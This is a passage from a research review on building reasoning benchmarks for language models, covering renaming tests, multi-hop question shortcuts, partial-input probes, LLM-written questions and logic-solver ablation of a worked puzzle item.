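On the original Einstein puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect. Their scores fell close to 0.2 when all five categories were replaced, and by about as much when the items were replaced with others from the same categories. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did better. It still scored well with two categories replaced, and it stayed significantly above chance when the new items came from the same categories. On the Zebra puzzle, R1 was the only model significantly above chance when more than two categories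 were replaced.

The same-category result is the most informative. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the GPT models had recalled a published solution and could not reconstruct it without the familiar items. Strange vocabulary is unlikely to explain it, because a clue about an azure house reads much like one about a yellow house. The uniform sentences don't explain it either, because most models did better on the Zebra puzzle with rephrased clues than with the original ones.

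Results on the unfamiliar puzzles that Beyer and Reed generated fit this explanation. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.20 on new five-by-five grids, exactly what random placement would give. But Beyer and Reed did not run the GPT models on these puzzles. The low scores are also out of date, since current frontier models solve nearly all of the generated grid puzzles in ZebraLogic.

Other renaming tests use Blocksworld, a planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks with a few permitted actions. Mystery Blocksworld gives the actions and conditions misleading names, such as "attack" for "pickup" and "harmony" for "handempty". In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, but only one with the misleading names and none with random names.

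A recent experiment found a smaller effect. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with increasing shares of the names replaced by meaningless strings:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with none of the original names. The problems were structurally identical in every version, so Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. That is reasonable if "interpret" includes recall, because Blocksworld is a standard test and the original names may also have helped the model recall plans it had seen.

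Some failures may come from the words used in the answer rather than the plan itself. Debnath and colleagues count a plan as invalid if it contains an action name that isn't in the renamed problem. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained to produce plans tended to ignore the new terms in renamed Blocksworld problems and write actions from the original version. None of its plans for the renamed problems were valid.

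Renaming also affected earlier reading-comprehension models. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found that three types of model did consistently worse across five datasets when the entities in the same questions were renamed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) substituted names from regions that are poorly represented in training data, such as Africa, and found that people's names were especially hard.

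These results make an alias edit harder to interpret, because it also replaces a familiar name with a less familiar expression. If accuracy falls after B1 starts referring to "the holder of pass 4", the solver may have failed to connect the phrase to Ana, or the phrase may have been harder to process. A control could call Ana "the holder of pass 4" everywhere, including in the list of possible openers. The solver would read the same awkward phrase but wouldn't need the roster, so a paired test of the two versions would show how much of the drop comes from tracking who the phrase refers to.

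### Finding evidence without shared words

Aliases might matter more in long texts, where a solver has to find the relevant sentence before reasoning about it. A common test of long-text reading hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a lot of irrelevant text, the "haystack". Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *NOLIMA* that the question and the needle often share words, so a model can find the needle by matching words. Their benchmark removes most of this overlap. For example, the needle might be a sentence about someone who lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to Paris.

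This is difficult for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) to 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another question-answering test, the two models scored about 85% at the shorter length and above 75% at the longer one. The tests differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of shared words alone.

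NoLiMa also tests aliases only indirectly. Its solver has to know already that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, whereas a valid alias edit states its mapping in the text. The solver of an aliased item therefore has to find a second sentence but doesn't have to recall an outside fact.

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions for AI agents that can browse the web and run code, and leaves out the name of the entity each question is about. A program picks an entity, such as a mountain, and collects at least three facts about it from a public database. A language model then writes a question that describes the entity through these facts and asks for a calculation based on its properties. One question describes the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, without naming it, and the agent needs the mountain's elevation for the calculation.

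The program discards a question if it is ambiguous or contains the entity's name or the answer. An editor of logic items could check aliases the same way, by searching for any sentence other than the roster line that contains both "Ana" and "pass 4". However, a search for exact names would find "Mount Fuji" but could miss "Fujisan", which identifies the mountain just as clearly.

Identifying the entity was easier than finding its properties. The strongest model in *DRBENCHER* identified the entities 86% of the time but answered only 20% of the questions correctly, mostly because it failed to retrieve the right properties. The low score partly reflects the design, since the program discards questions that the model writing them can reliably solve. Human reviewers also judged only 76% of the question-and-answer pairs valid. Still, the 86% identification rate suggests that a capable agent can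 usually work out who or what a description refers to, even when it has to search the web.

### The evidence on aliases themselves

There is much less direct evidence about the effect of giving one entity two names and explaining the connection in the text. *HyperLogic* includes aliases among the six operators for its easier tier, HyperLogic-Base, but does not compare accuracy on the same items with and without aliases. Because an item can combine several operators, the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the hardened ones doesn't show how much the aliases contributed.

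The library for the harder tier, HyperLogic-Hard, omits aliases and counterfactuals, two of the six operators. Zhang and colleagues designed that tier to enlarge the set of possible worlds and to stop solvers from splitting that set into independent parts. Aliases do neither, which may be why the library omits them. Their breakdown of accuracy by hardening strategy covers only the harder tier, so it has no figure for aliases.

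The error analysis for HyperLogic-Base comes closest to showing what aliases add. A language model sorted each wrong answer into one of nine categories. Mistakes about entities fall under "semantic modelling", which accounts for 12 to 26% of errors, depending on the model tested. But that category also covers misread rules, conditions, times and evidence. A model that confused two names might also leave out a valid case, and the classifier could then have labelled the error an incomplete list instead.

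## Can a question that looks multi-step still be solved by a shortcut?

An alias adds a step only if the solver has to resolve it. Solvers can often skip that step. The best evidence comes from multi-hop question answering, where each question is meant to need facts from at least two documents.

Most of the early experiments used HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. In its standard form, the model reads the two paragraphs that the question needs and eight distractors on similar subjects. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The paragraph about the reserve identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the paragraph about the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

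A question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve protects looks as if it takes two steps. But Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. A solver can therefore find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name, without resolving the alias "the animal whose habitat the reserve protects" to the bonobo.

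Min and colleagues tested how common this is by building a model that could not combine paragraphs. It read the question with each paragraph separately and kept the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference (100 is a perfect match). The best published systems, which could combine paragraphs, scored about 70.

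People could skip the first step too. On 200 questions like the bonobo one, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without the paragraph for the first step.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 contained more description than they needed. For example, one describes the founder of a company as an American industrialist, which is unnecessary because the company had only one founder. Eight were ordinary one-step questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could repair the 35 but not the 26 or the eight, which have a shortcut whatever the other paragraphs contain.

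Questions that compare two things were harder to answer by a shortcut. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on questions like whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, which requires knowing both birth dates.

### Adding a rival answer

A solver can skip steps in a multi-step question if the text contains only one possible answer. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) gives the example of a question that asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One paragraph names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and another places its headquarters in Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so the solver can answer "Mumbai" without finding out where Warrier worked. The obvious fix is to add another possible answer, which Jiang and Bansal did with false documents.

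Jiang and Bansal copied the second paragraph, changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaced the company's name with an unrelated Wikipedia title. The text now mentions two headquarters, and the solver needs the paragraph about Warrier to choose between them.

The false document passes the live test for distractors, at least for a solver who assumes that the answer is somewhere in the text. Without the paragraph about Warrier, that solver has two possible answers, Mumbai and Delhi, if the false document is present, but only Mumbai if it is absent.

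Min and colleagues looked for real paragraphs instead. For each question, they took 50 similar Wikipedia paragraphs and chose the eight that their own model rated most likely to contain the answer. In a stricter version, they first limited the candidates to paragraphs about the same type of thing, such as a person.

Both teams tested models before and after retraining them on questions with the new distractors. The first two rows are F1 scores, and the last two are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

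| Model and new distractors | Original distractors | New distractors | New distractors, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph model, real paragraphs | 67.1 | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Single-paragraph model, real paragraphs of the same type | 67.1 | 40.7 | 58.4 |
| Jiang and Bansal's baseline, false documents | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Jiang and Bansal's two-step model, trained to identify its evidence, false documents | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

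The score dropped to 46.8 partly because Min and colleagues picked the paragraphs that their model found most convincing. The recovery to 60.1 is more informative because the retrained model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so many of the questions must have had a shortcut that the original model failed to find.

The recovery of Jiang and Bansal's models is harder to interpret because these models could read all the paragraphs together. They may have learned to connect the two facts or to recognise false documents. One giveaway would have been a substituted title that appeared nowhere else in the text, so Jiang and Bansal added the real document with that title.

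They found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions. But false documents cannot fix every question. One question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, and it can be answered from a single paragraph that names the film, identifies it as her debut and lists its producers.

### Do models actually skip the connection?

A question may have a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tried to measure how much of a model's score comes from what they call disconnected reasoning, in which the model never uses one needed fact to select or interpret another. Their example requires finding when the Cold War started and then which country became independent at that time. A model can answer "India" by finding the only paragraph that gives a date for a country's independence.

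For a question with two needed facts, their probe works as follows:

1. Remove one fact from the text and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that fact back, remove the other, and do the same.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.

If that answer is correct, the model could have reached it without seeing both facts together. The *n* facts a question needs can be split into two groups in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways, and the probe counts the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning if any split produces the right answer.

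XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but according to the probe, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler, older model got about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent progress over it came from getting better at shortcuts.

The probe can be unfair to a model that learned one of the facts in training. For example, a model that has learned when the Cold War started can connect that date to India's independence without the paragraph that supplies it. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is presumably greater with current models because they have learned far more facts.

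Trivedi and colleagues also used their probe to edit the questions. Each question comes with three versions of the text, one with both facts and two with one of them missing. The model has to recognise which versions are sufficient, and it scores nothing unless it judges all three correctly. A version of XLNet trained for disconnected reasoning could reach 59.8 before the edit and 40.7 after it. Stricter scoring might explain some of the drop, although Trivedi and colleagues argue that it wouldn't lower the score of a model that connects the facts.

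The three versions blocked more disconnected reasoning than false documents did. When XLNet also had to identify the supporting sentences, it could score 47 through disconnected reasoning with false documents, 36 with the three versions, and 33 with both edits.

### Choosing steps that depend on each other

Another approach is to keep the shortcut out when writing the question. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explain with a simple model why adding steps isn't enough. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a question has *k* steps. Working through all of them succeeds with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. If the model can answer the last step on its own with probability *r*, the shortcut succeeds with probability *r*, however many steps come before it. The question rewards doing every step only if

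*r* < *p<sup>k</sup>*.

A model that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.9 completes all four steps correctly with probability *p*<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66. If it can guess the last step 70% of the time, it does better by ignoring the other three. An editor who adds steps before an easily guessed last step therefore increases the shortcut's advantage.

Trivedi and colleagues built the MuSiQue benchmark by joining one-step questions from existing datasets. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Before joining two questions, they hid the linking name in the second one and trained models to answer it without that name. They rejected the pair if the models could usually still tell who succeeded the unnamed person. Only 26.5% of the candidate last steps passed this test.

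Adding this filter lowered the score of a model that read only one paragraph from 59.2 to 32.0 on the resulting questions. The score of a model that read everything fell less, from 60.6 to 42.3, as expected if the filter mainly removes shortcuts.

Memorization was an even larger problem. Trivedi and colleagues normally keep training and test questions separate, down to their individual steps and answers. When they split the questions at random instead, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that wasn't given the question scored 69.5.

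### What partial-input tests can show

A partial-input test checks whether a model can still answer an item when part of it is withheld. The test takes several forms, and success means something different in each.

The simplest test is to ask the question without the background. A correct answer then comes from prior knowledge, a hint in the wording, or luck. For a multiple-choice item, another test is to show the options without the question. A model that beats chance has found a pattern in the options, like the one in the four options for the dinner question in *SEABED*. If there are no options, the closest equivalent is to show the background without the question.

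One can also remove a single needed fact. If the answer stays correct, the fact may be unnecessary, another passage may supply it, or the model may already know it. (This tests a model's behaviour, whereas deleting a rule and running a logic solver tests the item itself.)

In the archive item, removing the statement that Cara was out of the building changes the correct answer from "Ana" to "Ana or Cara". A model that still answers "Ana" apparently didn't need the statement. But if the prompt requires one name, a careful solver would also pick Ana half the time. The prompt should therefore allow the model to answer that the text doesn't determine the answer, as the three-version edit of HotpotQA did.

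Trivedi and colleagues ran several partial-input tests on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions based on Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores for models they trained on each kind of input.

| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |

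A model that never saw the questions still scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A benchmark maker who only tested models on the questions without the paragraphs would have missed most of this problem.

A recent test also found questions that current language models could answer without the background. For *RECON*, Arya (2026) generated 24 long criminal, medical and financial case files and 1,604 questions about them. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash first attempted every question without the file. At least two of the three models answered 190 questions (11.8%) correctly. Because the cases are invented, the models can't have known the facts, so the correct answers must have come from the wording, the options, general plausibility or luck.

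Luck could account for some of them. If three models guessed blindly on a question with six options and one correct answer, at least two would be right 7.4% of the time. Arya told the models to abstain unless they were confident, which reduces lucky guesses but also hides questions that a model could solve with a reasonable hunch.

Arya removed the 190 questions before the main evaluation, which matters because the benchmark is hard. The best model reading the full file answered 22.4% of the remaining questions correctly. It would have scored about 32% if the 190 questions had been kept and it had answered them all correctly.

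Failure on a partial-input test is much weaker evidence than success, because a shortcut may exist even though the model tested didn't find it. Min and colleagues discovered this when they retrained their model. Similarly, when Trivedi and colleagues repeated their MuSiQue filter using models trained on the finished benchmark, only 79% of the last steps in the validation questions passed. The models could answer the rest without the step before.

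A shortcut may also need the whole text. In the original archive item, a solver can find Ana by counting favourable mentions. Removing the statement that Ana was in the building leaves all three people with one mention each, so counting fails. A solver's failure on the shortened text therefore doesn't show that it had reasoned from that statement.

These limits matter because researchers still use MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests its models on all 2,417 answerable questions in the development set. *ConRAG* (2026) overstates what the filter does when it says that a question is kept only if no step can be answered without the one before it. The filter showed only that Longformer, a model from 2020, usually couldn't answer the last step alone. Current models are better at reading comprehension and have probably memorized many of the Wikipedia facts, so researchers would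 need to repeat the tests to find out how many of the questions still require every step.

### Checks in current benchmarks

When a solver can search the web, the benchmark maker can't control which documents the solver reads. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes how students at Peking University dealt with this in QuestBench, a set of 256 humanities and social science questions for AI systems that do online research.

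Their checklist covers three shortcuts. The question writer searches for a web page that already contains the solution, and replaces any detail that identifies the answer by itself, such as a book's ISBN. For a question with several steps, the writer also searches for details from the start and end together, leaving out the middle. If that search finds the answer, the steps have to depend more closely on one another.

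One QuestBench question starts from a quoted passage in a book about Spanish visual culture. The solver has to identify the book, find the person it is dedicated to, and name the film that this person analyses in chapter 4 of a 2002 book. To test whether the dedication is necessary, one could search for the quoted passage along with the film chapter and the date. If that led to the film, the question would require fewer steps than it seems to.

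Reviewers then try at least three different searches to find a direct route. This check is sensible but not very thorough, since the AI systems averaged between 14 and 62 searches and page visits per question and may find a route that the reviewers missed. The low scores don't rule out shortcuts either. The best system, GPT-5.5, passed 57.6% of the questions and may have used shortcuts on some of them.

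*RECON* requires multiple-choice questions to be written so that a solver can't reject any wrong option from the question alone, a rule that applies equally well to logic items. If the archive question were "Which person with a valid pass opened the archive?" and one option were "Ben, whose pass had lapsed", the solver could cross out Ben without reading the log. The same instructions require all the options to have a similar format, length and level of detail, so that the correct one doesn't stand out.

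The rule is part of a prompt for a language model that rewrites the questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished options comply. The test without case files is a partial check. It can catch a question whose options give the whole answer away, but it may miss one whose options let a model eliminate only four of the six, because a model with two options left should abstain if it isn't confident.

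A question that looks multi-step would still reward guessing if a model could rule out some options without the intended reasoning. *RECON* gives 1 point for a correct choice and deducts 0.2 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among six options has an expected score of 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 0.2 = 0. If the model rules out four wrong options, a guess between the remaining two has an expected score of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A test for weak options should therefore make the model choose every time and compare its accuracy with chance.

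### When a language model writes the questions

Pipelines that make questions harder often use language models to write the edits. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied how this affects a benchmark by having GPT-4 Turbo produce new versions of two reading tests: DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation.

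CondaQA pairs the same question with several versions of a passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, it destroys the guitar too. A model asked whether he could use his guitar after the fire will get one version wrong if it ignores what the exception covers. This kind of test complements partial-input tests because the model always has the full text.

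Gill and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompts until most of the output followed the original guidelines. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and generated work without knowing which was which, and generally liked the generated work at least as much.

For the comparison of difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only generated questions that they judged valid and for which at least two of three human annotators agreed on the answer. An earlier version of the paper gives these accuracies on CondaQA, in percent:

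| Model | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 |

Every model scored at least slightly higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. The samples were small. The human-written scores are consistent with a set of about 116 questions, which gives each score a standard error of around four points. Many of the differences between neighbouring models could therefore be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's 14-point gain.

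The generated questions may be easier because they contain shortcuts. Gill and colleagues suggest that these questions might follow systematic patterns or lack the variety of human writing, and found that the human-written CondaQA questions were considerably longer. But the generated questions may also be easier because they require less reasoning. Partial-input tests on both versions would help separate these explanations.

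The result may not carry over to hardening pipelines, which select for difficulty. Gill and colleagues wrote their prompts to produce valid questions, and they note that breaking the task into small, checkable parts may have made the questions easier. Their comparison still shows that careful readers can approve of a set of questions without noticing that it is easier for models, so reviewing the questions can't replace testing models on them.

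## How can logic show that an edit changed the required reasoning?

Testing models on partial inputs reveals only the shortcuts that those particular models find. With a logic solver, a benchmark maker can examine the item itself and find out which statements its correct answers depend on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the item into variables, the values each can have, and named constraints, noting which sentence each constraint comes from.
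2. Compute the answer to every question.
3. Remove one statement at a time and record which answers change.
4. Do the same with pairs of statements.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of ablation, which means removing an element and observing what changes. Here is the archive item with the distractor, the branches and the alias combined:

> Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cara opened the archive at 9 pm. That person was in the building at 9 pm and had a pass that was valid that evening. A pass is valid if and only if the day's log shows it as active or renewed. Renewals logged after 9 pm do not count for that evening. The log shows Ana's and Cara's passes as active and Ben's as lapsed. A later entry shows that Ben's pass was renewed at 10 pm. Exactly one of the three holds pass 4, and the roster shows that it is Ana. At 9 pm Ana and Ben were in the building. Cara may or may not have been in the building,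 and the alarm may or may not have been armed. (B1) If the alarm was armed, the holder of pass 4 did not open the archive. (B2) If Cara was in the building, the alarm was armed.

### Translating the item

The solver has four things to settle: the opener *o* (Ana, Ben or Cara), Cara's whereabouts *c* (in or out), the alarm *a* (armed or off), and the holder of pass 4, *h* (Ana, Ben or Cara). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations before any rule applies. These are the main constraints:

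| Name | Sentence it comes from | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | That person was in the building | *o* was in the building |
| Pass | That person had a valid pass | *o*'s pass was valid |
| Validity | A pass counts as valid if and only if... | valid ⇔ active or renewed |
| Late renewal | Renewals logged after 9 pm do not count | exception to Validity: ignore renewals after 9 pm |
| Roster | Ana holds pass 4 | *h* = Ana |
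| B1 | If the alarm was armed... | *a* = armed → *o* ≠ *h* |
| B2 | If Cara was in the building... | *c* = in → *a* = armed |

Six more constraints each record one fact: the status of each pass, Ben's renewal, and the presence of Ana and of Ben. This brings the total to 13. The two sentences that begin "Exactly one" don't need their own constraints, because they define the possible values of *o* and *h*.

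*HyperLogic* (Zhang et al.) requires every constraint to cite a claim in the text and express only one assertion. It also requires each variable to be named in the text's own words, so that a reader can compare the solver's worlds with the text.

They forbid "unknown" as a value because it silently excludes worlds that are actually possible. If a translator recorded Cara's whereabouts as "unknown", she would not count as being in the building, and the world in which she opened the archive would be excluded. The correct translation leaves the variable free to be "in" or "out".

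The translation also has to specify how to treat missing information. Suppose we delete the sentence about Ben's renewal. If the translation leaves open whether his pass was renewed, the solver will still include cases in which it was, and the distractor will seem to have no effect even without the late-renewal rule. The results below therefore treat the log as complete, so a renewal it doesn't show did not happen. The item should state this, for instance with "The log has no other entries about these passes." HyperLogic's translators have to report where they relied on a sentence like this to treat a list as complete.

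### Checking the translation

HyperLogic has three checks on whether the constraints match the text. The first, coverage, requires every sentence to be accounted for. If a translator skipped B2, no constraint would cite it.

The next check is for missing rules. The solver produces worlds that the constraints allow, and a reader decides whether the text forbids any of them. If B2 is missing from the constraints, one of these worlds has Cara in the building with the alarm off, which the text forbids.

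The last check is for invented rules. Suppose a translator assumes that nobody could open the archive with the alarm armed, and adds the constraint *a* = off. Then only one world remains, in which Ana opened the archive. Removing the constraint brings back the world in which Cara opened it with the alarm armed. Nothing in the text rules out that world, so the translator invented the constraint.

This check can miss an invented rule that has no effect on the item as written. For example, a translator might read B2 as working in both directions, so that the alarm was armed if *and only if* Cara was in the building. The item still has the same two worlds, and removing the invented half adds no new ones. But the mistake matters once something else changes. If B1 is removed, the correct translation allows four combinations of opener, whereabouts and alarm, while the faulty one allows three.

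The citation rule is a better defence here. If each constraint contains one assertion, the invented half needs its own sentence to cite, and there isn't one. In *LLMEval-Logic*, Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in models' translations. The models wrote a one-way rule as a two-way rule, often without changing the answer. A solver result that matches the reference answer is therefore weak evidence that the translation is right.

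The answers must also be derived from the constraints. According to HyperLogic's instructions, pasting in answers worked out elsewhere is the most expensive failure on record, and no automated tool catches it. If the answers were pasted in, an ablation would make every statement look irrelevant, because the answers would never change.

### The results for the full item

The table gives the answers to three questions after each removal. The last column counts combinations of opener, Cara's whereabouts and alarm.

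| Removed | Who could have opened it? | Who opened it if the alarm was armed? | Who opened it if Cara was in? | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ana or Cara | Cara | Cara | 2 |
| Ben's renewal | Ana or Cara | Cara | Cara | 2 |
| Late-renewal rule | Ana, Ben or Cara | Ben or Cara | Ben or Cara | 5 |
| Ben's renewal and late-renewal rule | Ana or Cara | Cara | Cara | 2 |
| B1 | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | 4 |
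| B2 | Ana or Cara | Cara | Ana or Cara | 4 |
| Roster line | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | 4 |
| B1 and B2 | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | 6 |
| B1 and roster line | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | 4 |

The answers to all three questions depend on the late-renewal rule. Removing it also increases the number of possible combinations from two to five, because Ben could then have opened the archive with Cara out and the alarm off, with Cara out and the alarm armed, or with Cara in and the alarm armed.

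Removing Ben's renewal alone seems to have no effect. The effect appears only when the late-renewal rule is removed too. Without that rule, there are five combinations if the renewal is present and two if it is absent. The distractor therefore passes the live test.

B1 and the roster line have identical rows, and removing both has no more effect than removing either one. We would expect this of an alias, because B1 restricts Ana only if the solver knows that she holds pass 4.

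As before, the first question needs neither the branches nor the alias, but its answer depends on the late-renewal rule, so the distractor still serves a purpose.

Thirteen constraints make 78 pairs, too many to check by hand, but a program can check them easily and could even test all 8,192 subsets. The number of subsets doubles with every added constraint, so for longer items the maker has to choose the most promising groups to test, such as each distractor with the rules that might defeat it. HyperLogic's items can also have too many worlds to fit in a computer's memory, so its translators have to use queries that count or test worlds without listing them all.

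### Why a statement with no effect may still belong

Zhang and colleagues map which statements affect the answers for each item, but they do not treat a statement with no effect at baseline as a defect. Ben's renewal shows one reason. A distractor should not change the baseline answers, but it may still affect the answer to a counterfactual question.

Some statements matter only as background, and an editor has to reverse them rather than delete them to see their role. Removing "Ben was in the building" never changes an answer in the table, whatever else the editor removes, because he could still have been there. If the text placed Ben elsewhere, he could not have opened the archive even without the late-renewal rule, and his renewal would no longer be a plausible distractor.

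Two sets of statements can also support the same conclusion. Suppose the editor adds a rule B3: "If Cara was in the building, Ana did not open the archive." This already follows from B1, B2 and the roster line, so removing B3 changes no answers. But with B3 present, removing any one of the other three no longer changes the answer to "Who opened it if Cara was in?" An editor who tests only single removals could conclude that none of the four matters to this question, but the solver needs either B3 or the other three together.

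B3 also makes the question easier, because contradicting "Ana opened the archive while Cara was in" now takes one statement instead of three. A benchmark maker should therefore compute the minimal cores for each question as well as the effect of each removal.

Some evidence suggests that redundant statements help models. *UNVEILING* (2025) studied linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out features of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. Most models scored lower on puzzles where more features had exactly enough examples to work them out. They scored higher when there were spare examples, even though removing one would not have changed the solution. This is a correlation across puzzles that may also differ in other ways. Adding and removing spare examples in the same puzzle would be a stronger test.

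### What the solver cannot see

A logic solver works on the translation, so it inherits the translator's errors. It also misses any reasoning steps the translator already did. If the translator had written B1 as *o* ≠ Ana, removing the roster line would have changed nothing. The ablation would then make the alias seem unnecessary, even though a reader of the text still has to look up who holds pass 4.

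A more serious limit is that a solver can reach an answer without reasoning through the rules it logically depends on. The answer "Cara" depends on several rules, but a solver can also guess it. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) gives an example from satisfiability problems, the family that includes 2-SAT. GPT-4 sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution simply because it was complex. That guess is often correct when a problem has a great many conditions, and it requires only noticing the problem's length, whereas a valid proof might take thousands of steps.

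*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found that an uneven mix of solvable and unsolvable problems can inflate accuracy in this way. It therefore tests models on matched pairs of one solvable and one unsolvable problem, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. Two versions of the archive item, one with Ana holding pass 4 and the other with Cara holding it, form a similar pair. Finding out whether a model gets both right by reasoning requires an experiment.

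### Can logic measure how much work a question takes?

Removing statements shows what an answer depends on but not how hard the answer is to find. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of this difficulty. The simplest is the size of the search space, which is the number of possible combinations before any clue is applied. The archive item has 36 combinations and would have 12 without the alias. By this measure the alias triples the difficulty, although a solver can resolve the alias by reading one line.

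*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested the measure on 1,000 grid puzzles. Each puzzle has *N* houses and *M* attributes, such as names or drinks. Every attribute has *N* values, one for each house, so the search space is (*N*!)<sup>*M*</sup>. A program starts with more clues than a puzzle needs and removes them one at a time, as long as the solution stays unique. The table lists some of the models tested and the percentage of puzzles each solved completely.

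| Model | Under 10<sup>3</sup> combinations | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | Over 10<sup>10</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Each model's accuracy falls steadily as the search space grows, but the point at which it collapses varies by model. The frontier models of 2026 solve nearly all of these puzzles, whatever their size.

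Larger puzzles also have more cells to fill, and a puzzle counts as wrong if any cell is wrong, so some of the drop may come from the scoring. A cleaner test would compare puzzles with the same number of cells. For example, a grid of two houses and six attributes and a grid of six houses and two attributes both have 12 cells, but the first has 64 combinations and the second has 518,400.

Lin and colleagues also counted solver conflicts, the points where a logic solver reaches a contradiction and has to back up. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by applying the clues one after another. Most models did poorly on puzzles with more than 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview generated about 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20, but its reasoning stopped getting longer above about 30.

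This evidence for conflicts as a measure is limited because conflicts tend to rise with size in grid puzzles. Verma (2026) tried to separate the two in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*. Each problem represents a network of points joined by lines. Every line is on or off, and a rule for each point sets whether an odd or even number of its lines must be on. All the problems are unsolvable. If the network is shaped like a ladder, there are short proofs of this. If it is an expander, a network whose parts are all well connected to each other, the shortest proof in the standard system grows exponentially with size. These two kinds of problem have almost the same number of conditions per variable. A third kind consists of random conditions, with more of them per variable.

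| Unsolvable problems | Median conflicts, about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 (% correct) | Llama 4 (% correct) | Mistral Large 3 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |

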